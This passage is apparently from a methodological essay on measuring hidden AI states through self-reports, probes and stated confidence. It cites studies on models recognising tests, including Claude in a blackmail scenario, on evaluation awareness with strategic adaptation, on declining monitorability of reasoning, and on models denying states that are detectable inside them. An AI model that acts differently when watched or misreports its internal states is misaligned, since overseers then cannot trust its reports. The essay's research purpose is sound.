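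In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. After they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

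A model can use information outside this reportable part. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the text. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. Similarly, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

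A model may fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. Asking about a state can also make it reportable, so a correct answer doesn't show that the state was reportable before the question. Nobody knows which states a question can make reportable.

A model may still be able to report some states outside the measured J-space. The lens has a direction only for concepts with a single-token name, so it can miss other concepts, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

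The J-space also affects models' reports of states that researchers didn't inject. In a blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in 71 per cent of runs, but in only 3 per cent after Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". This suggests that the statements depend on those directions. But removing them also makes it harder for the model to write those words, so the drop doesn't show how much the removal reduced the model's recognition that it was being tested.

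### Training to affirm or deny

Developers can train a model to make or avoid statements about itself regardless of its internal state. If a model always denies being in a state, its reports have a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and they give a lower bound of 0 per cent on how often the state occurs. If it always affirms the state, those values are reversed and the reports give an upper bound of 100 per cent. Investigators learn nothing from either bound. Most models fall between these extremes, and whether their reports overstate or understate how often a state occurs depends on their sensitivity and specificity, which nobody has measured for most states.

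In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) tested 115 models for denials of preferences and experience. In each conversation, the model first expressed preferences and chose a creative task, and was then asked about its experience. DeTure argues that training a model to deny preferences it visibly has makes its other self-reports less trustworthy. The argument is strongest for preferences, because researchers can compare the model's denial with its choices. They can't check a denial of experience this way, so they can't tell whether it is an error.

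A model can also deny a state that is detectable inside it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. The model normally denied any injection, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Information about which of nine concepts they had injected also rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17, so the document did more than make the model agree.

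A model's claim to be conscious is no easier to interpret than a denial. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers computed a direction from the difference between answers affirming and denying consciousness. Steering a model along this direction changed its reports accordingly. But the direction encodes a tendency to give one kind of answer, so the result doesn't show that the answer depends on the state it describes.

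In experiments, suppressing the J-space made Claude models describe their own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, but it did the same to their descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the J-space may support writing about experience in general. Consistent self-reports aren't necessarily accurate either. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding that models' reports of their personality are stable but don't match their behaviour.

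### Using a report without trusting it

An investigator can still measure error rates for a state she can switch on. In the British example, she could take conversations with no clues about the user's nationality, add a vector for "British user" to half of them, and ask the model what it had inferred. If it answers "British" much more often with the vector, its reports depend on something the vector changes. To check for false alarms, she would also need conversations that mention Britain for other reasons, such as a request to summarise a BBC article.

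Suppose these tests put sensitivity between 0.2 and 0.4 and specificity between 0.95 and 1. If the model reports the inference in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate between 14 and 50 per cent. This range holds only if the model reports natural inferences about as reliably as injected ones. A researcher can partly check this by comparing the model's reports with a probe's results on the same conversations.

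With text-only access, she can't inject anything. She can report how often the model claims the inference, how much this changes with the wording of the question, and whether another model that reads the same conversation gives the same answers. If the other model does just as well, the reports may contain nothing beyond what the conversation shows. If the first model does better, it may have used information about its own state, but she would still need error rates to turn its claims into a bound.

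## Keeping a bound valid when conditions change

An error rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Harder questions, a different prompt or a model update can change the rate, and can make a proxy that understated a hidden quantity overstate it instead. A model's stated confidence is a good example because researchers have compared it with internal measures under many conditions.

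### Stated confidence, internal confidence and accuracy

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and how sure it is. It answers "Sydney, 70 per cent", having given the word "Sydney" a probability of 90 per cent. If internal confidence is defined as token probability, the stated figure understates it by 20 percentage points. The figure also overstates the chance that the answer is right, because the capital is Canberra. A study that compares stated confidence only with accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well stated confidence reflects internal confidence.

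An investigator can also define internal confidence as the output of a probe trained on the activations. The two definitions can give different values. A model asked to guess a coin toss might assign "heads" a probability of 90 per cent because it tends to favour that answer, while a probe trained to predict correct answers might assign it 50 per cent.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether models simply convert token probabilities into a stated number or separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that these experiments found information in the activations that improves predictions of stated confidence over token probabilities alone. The stated number is therefore probably not just a rounded token probability.

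### Errors that cancel

In this invented example, a model is too modest about easy questions and too bold about hard ones:

| Questions | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| Hard | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Three easy for every hard one | 81.25% | 81.25% | 0 |
| One easy for every three hard | 53.75% | 73.75% | +20 points |

An investigator who tests the model on the first mixture will find no average error, although stated confidence is wrong for both kinds of question. If users then ask mostly hard questions, it will overstate internal confidence by 20 points without any change in the model. In general, the pooled error is

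$$E=\sum_c w_c\,e_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of questions asked under condition $c$ and $e_c$ is the average error under that condition. When some of the errors are positive and others negative, $E$ can take either sign depending on the shares.

Studies comparing stated confidence with accuracy have found this reversal. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. They calculated the true probability from US life tables. On the hardest version, with the smallest margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2 per cent, but their chance of being right was 9.6 per cent. On the easiest version, with a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5 per cent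 and their chance of being right was 92.0 per cent. These errors would cancel on average in a test with about 32 per cent of the hardest questions and 68 per cent of the easiest.

Evidence of the same reversal against internal confidence is weaker. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. The mismatch was worst where models had low accuracy and spread their probability over many possible first tokens. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models tended instead to be higher than stated confidence. But in most of those tests, the models reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written that the answer is C, it will give "C" a high probability, even if it would have given it a low one beforehand.

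These two results fit the invented example, since the stated number was too high where models struggled and too low on a set of tasks where they were right 79 per cent of the time. But the models and prompts differed, so neither study shows a single model's error changing sign as questions get harder. (*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) illustrates a case in which a model stated 59 per cent for a correct answer with a token confidence of 90. The token scores for its four options add up to 300 per cent, so they can't be the model's probabilities of choosing each one.)

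In one model, the gap between stated and internal confidence changed little when images were degraded. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs, each with four possible names, and degraded the images in several ways. In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent. Stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points, to 87 per cent, and average token probability, the measure of internal confidence, fell by 5.7 points, to about 83 per cent. On these dark photographs, stated confidence was therefore about 4 points above average internal confidence but 65 points above accuracy.

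Similar averages can also hide a poor match between individual answers. On moderately dark images, token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence. In severe low light, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.68, with heavily overlapping intervals. Ferdous also reports AUCs of 0.92 and 0.49 on undamaged images, but the model got only one of those 100 wrong, so both AUCs depend on how that one answer ranked.

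### When the internal measure depends on the prompt

An answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested the size of this effect with five open-weight models and four sets of questions. Each model gave a best guess and stated the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability after different prompts.

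The average token score was 14.9 per cent after the bare question and 73.2 per cent after the prompt that had produced the answer. A stated confidence of 50 per cent would overstate the first score by 35 points and understate the second by 23. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the token score was below accuracy in 18 with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

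The prompt also changed which answers looked most certain. The AUC of the token score rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt, while the AUC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence was the better guide to correctness if they used the bare question, but that the token score was better if they used the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, not from where the answer began.

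Kim and Kang tested whether the score after the bare question was low only because the model had produced the answer under another prompt. They collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. After the bare question, the two sets received nearly the same scores, differing by 0.008 on average. Kim and Kang recommend scoring an answer with the prompt that produced it if the score will help decide whether to give that answer, and reporting the full prompt in any case.

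Probes have the same problem. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly in 50 attempts. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

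Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the model encodes how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state. That is plausible, but scores read from perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the activations usually vary along both directions at once. The first probe was also trained on records of right and wrong answers, so it predicts accuracy. This doesn't show whether the model uses the same information as its own confidence.

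They then calculated directions for confidence and accuracy from differences between average activations. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between these directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. The two extremes come from different layers, 21 and 15, so they don't measure the change at any one layer. The reversal still suggests that a proxy checked with one kind of prompt may fail with another. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tests a way around this by asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them in the same response.

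### Before and after criticism

A model's internal confidence can change during a conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and let the first model choose again. They showed the first model its original answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

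They measured confidence from the logits, after adjusting them to match accuracy as closely as possible, and did not ask the models to state it. They compared the result with what Bayes' rule would give. If a model starts with confidence $c$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $r$ disagrees, its confidence should become

$$\frac{c\,(1-r)}{c\,(1-r)+(1-c)\,r}.$$

A model that is 80 per cent confident in its answer should drop to 63 per cent when an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell after disagreement by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. A drop that large would take the model in this example to about 37 per cent.

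The table gives the difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the Bayesian value, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own answer made the model too confident, and disagreement made it too doubtful when its answer was hidden. When the model saw both its answer and disagreement, the two effects largely offset each other. The average of all six figures is only +2.3 points, so an investigator who pooled the trials would think the model updated its confidence almost correctly. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-4o. Newer models may react differently to criticism.

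The study didn't collect stated confidence, so it doesn't show how well stated confidence would have tracked these changes. If a model's internal confidence fell from 80 to 37 per cent and it still stated 80 per cent, it would overstate its confidence by 43 points.

*Not One Belief* (2026) measured both the probability of a model's answer and the model's stated confidence over the course of a conversation. In 172 of one set of 200 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B about trivia questions, the probability of the answer rose after a follow-up message while stated confidence stayed the same or fell (it fell in 51). In Phi-4, stated confidence moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's after all four main types of message. The disagreement between the two measures appeared across models, but its direction varied.

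### A new domain

A probe can fail in a new domain because it learned something specific to the old one. For example, a probe trained on travel conversations to detect whether a model has inferred that its user is British might rely on words like "Leeds" and "Heathrow", which will mostly be missing from conversations about cooking. Earlier examples include the truth probes that failed on negated sentences and the test-recognition probe that did no better than guessing on real conversations.

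The probe may also rank conversations as well as before but give them all higher or lower scores. Suppose its scores average 2 when the model has made the inference and 0 when it hasn't, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the investigator flags anything above 1. If the model makes the inference in half of the conversations, she will flag 50 per cent of them, which is the correct share. The table shows what happens if a new domain shifts every score by the same amount.

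| Shift in scores | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 50% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 26% |

The error in the reported rate can change even when the AUC doesn't, so the investigator has to measure sensitivity and specificity again at the cutoff she uses.

Villuri and colleagues tested a probe on logic problems, with partly encouraging results. It worked well on logical structures absent from its training data. But each structure appeared in all 20 subject areas, so the training data covered every subject in the test, and the result doesn't show that the probe would transfer to a new one. The probe scored 0.994 when the researchers made a conclusion false by negating it, but 0.76 to 0.81 when they swapped one named thing for another. Most of the false conclusions in the main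 test were negations or similar reversals, so a domain with more subtle errors would lower the overall score.

Villuri and colleagues also describe a probe "trained on Qwen3-0.6B structures" that scored 0.990 on the activations of Phi-3.5, a model from another developer. The two models' activation vectors have different lengths, so the same weights could not work on both, and the researchers presumably trained the probe on Phi's own activations. If so, the result shows that both models encode the property, but an investigator would still need labelled examples from each new model.

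A steering vector used on a new task can still shift a model's output in the same direction but by a different amount. Miao and Ungar made a vector for stated confidence from maths problems and used it on general-knowledge questions from MMLU. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised average stated confidence from 3.6 to 76.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 58.3 to 68.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

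Corrections can fail in the same way as probes. Ferdous fitted a correction, apparently to the model's stated confidence, on undamaged photographs. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but in severe low light it increased the gap from 0.650 to 0.756. The correction had been fitted to raise confidence because the model was nearly always right in good light.

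### A new model or training stage

Models differ widely in how much their stated confidence falls with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as their age-at-death questions got harder. A value near 1 means stated confidence hardly responded to difficulty, and one near 0 means it fell about as much as it should. The value was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.874 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. An investigator who lowered R1's stated confidence on hard questions by the amount that suits Haiku 3 would turn a small error into a large one in the other direction.

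Which questions are hard also depends on the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a model's record on similar past tasks. Among questions of equal general difficulty, this estimate still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did, by 0.05 in AUC. Another model's record didn't provide the same information. An investigator therefore can't sort questions into easy and hard once and reuse the groups for every later model.

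Further training can change a proxy while the internal representation stays nearly the same. Heidari and colleagues compared the internal direction that separates test-like from ordinary prompts at four stages of training the Olmo 3 models. The direction changed considerably between the base model and the first stage of post-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Between later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998. Yet the share of the 32B model's responses in which a judge found any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.4 per cent after the first stage of post-training to 6.1 per cent in the final version.

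Part of the rise could be real, because a stable direction doesn't show that the model recognised tests equally often at each stage. The trend also depends on the cutoff. Between the base model and the final version, responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9 to 6.1 per cent, but responses with explicit awareness or strategic adaptation fell from 0.53 to 0.13 per cent. That fall is from about 16 to about 4 responses out of 3,000 for each model, so it may not mean much.

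Training stages are also hard to compare under identical conditions, because a base model continues text and a post-trained model expects a conversation. When Villuri and colleagues gave the post-trained 0.6B model the base model's prompt format, its logit margin ranked the logic problems with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.91 for the base model. In its usual format, the post-trained model had an AUC of 0.887. Someone who used the base format for both would wrongly conclude that post-training had removed most of the information from the output.

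### Training that rewards the proxy

Training can also change a proxy by rewarding the output that investigators read. Villuri and colleagues point out that people tend to reward fluent and confident answers, while nothing in that process directly supervises the activations. Miao and Ungar's results fit this concern. Without steering, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 87.8 per cent, while the two averages they give for the base version on MMLU were far lower, at 48.5 and 18.7 per cent. The comparison doesn't show whether internal confidence rose too, or which part of post-training was responsible for the difference.

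The effect on a bound depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model recognises a test in 5 per cent of transcripts, states this in 60 per cent of those cases (the sensitivity), and never states it falsely. Such statements then appear in 3 per cent of transcripts. If training discourages them and sensitivity falls to 15 per cent, they appear in only 0.75 per cent. That is still a valid lower bound, but an investigator who divides it by the old sensitivity will report a rate of 1.25 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent.

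Training that encourages the statements can make the bound invalid, whereas training that discourages them only loosens it. If sensitivity rises to 0.9 but the model also claims to recognise a test in 4 per cent of the transcripts where it does not, the count becomes 8.3 per cent, which exceeds the true rate and so is no longer a lower bound.

Training that makes a model's stated confidence more accurate can make it a worse proxy for internal confidence. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 40 per cent on hard questions and answers 25 per cent of them correctly. If a developer trains it to state 25 per cent, users get a better guide to its accuracy, but if its internal confidence stays at 40 per cent, an investigator who relies on the stated figure will underestimate it by 15 points.

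In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that readers could infer less from it. Error rates measured on an earlier model's reasoning may therefore not apply to Astra, which is a good reason to measure them again, whatever caused the decline. The decline isn't evidence by itself that training rewarded the reasoning text, because it can have several causes.

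A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a proxy out of training and using it only for measurement, but the developer then can't use the proxy to correct the behaviour it reveals. Training on other outputs can also affect the proxy indirectly, so even a proxy kept out of training needs checking.

### Re-checking the error

The investigator first lists the conditions that could change the error, such as difficulty, domain, prompt, stage of the conversation and model version. She then measures the average error under each condition, using cases where she can measure the internal state. For stated confidence, she could record token probabilities under the prompt that users will use.

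Questions are hard to sort by difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models can identify the very hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings for the rest barely follow their own success rates. Uncertainty about the next token is also a poor measure. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), its correlations with difficulty were only 0.262 and 0.236 on two datasets, and variation among a model's answers was a better guide. Scoring repeated attempts at each question would be more direct, but it takes more computation and isn't possible when nobody can grade the answers.

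The next step is to test whether the sign of each average error is clear. Suppose the errors on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval extends about 6 points either side of the average. An average error of −10 points is then clearly negative, but an average of −3 could have either sign. Someone who tests 20 conditions in which the true error is zero should also expect about one to show a clear sign by chance. A clear sign for the average supports a bound only on the average, because stated confidence could be 10 points too low on average across easy questions and still too high on some of them.

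She should also insert cases with a known state into each new batch, since her list of conditions may be incomplete. If a proxy used to detect 30 of 50 known cases and now detects 15, its sensitivity has almost certainly fallen. With 10 cases, a drop from 6 to 3 could easily be chance. The inserted cases need to be as difficult as real ones, because easy cases can make a proxy look better than it is. Models gave an average confidence of only 18.3 per cent to answers that Kim and Kang supplied from entirely different questions, but they gave plausible wrong answers only 5.6 points less confidence than correct ones.

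All these measurements need to be repeated after every model update, and also after changes to the system prompt, because cutoffs depend on the prompt. Repeating them takes staff time and can delay a release. A developer could reduce this work by running a small set of known cases after each minor change and the full set only when the results shift, but a small set will miss small changes.

If the investigator can't tell which condition applies to a case, she should assume the worst case among all the conditions that might apply. In the invented example, stated confidence is on average between 10 points too low and 30 points too high. If a batch has an average stated confidence of 75 per cent and she doesn't know the mix of easy and hard questions, the average internal confidence is between 45 and 85 per cent, ignoring sampling error. The table shows her options for that batch.

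| Choice | What she can report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the questions by difficulty | A separate figure for each group | Needs a reliable measure of difficulty and more data |
| Assume the original averages still hold | 58.3% | Wrong if either average has changed |
| Give only the worst case in one direction | At least 45%, or at most 85% | May rule out a use that would have been safe |
| Give a range with both ends | 45–85% | May be too wide to support a decision |
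| Withhold the claim | No figure | Leaves others to wait or rely on different evidence |

The second row uses averages of 85 per cent on easy questions and 70 on hard ones, so an overall average of 75 means that a third of the questions were easy. This gives the most precise answer, but the investigator hasn't re-checked those averages. If she has no measured limits on the error, she can't calculate the range in the fourth row. Unless credible assumptions supply some limits, as in partial identification, she should withhold the claim. Withholding it is also risky, because a company with a release date may treat a missing result as reassuring.
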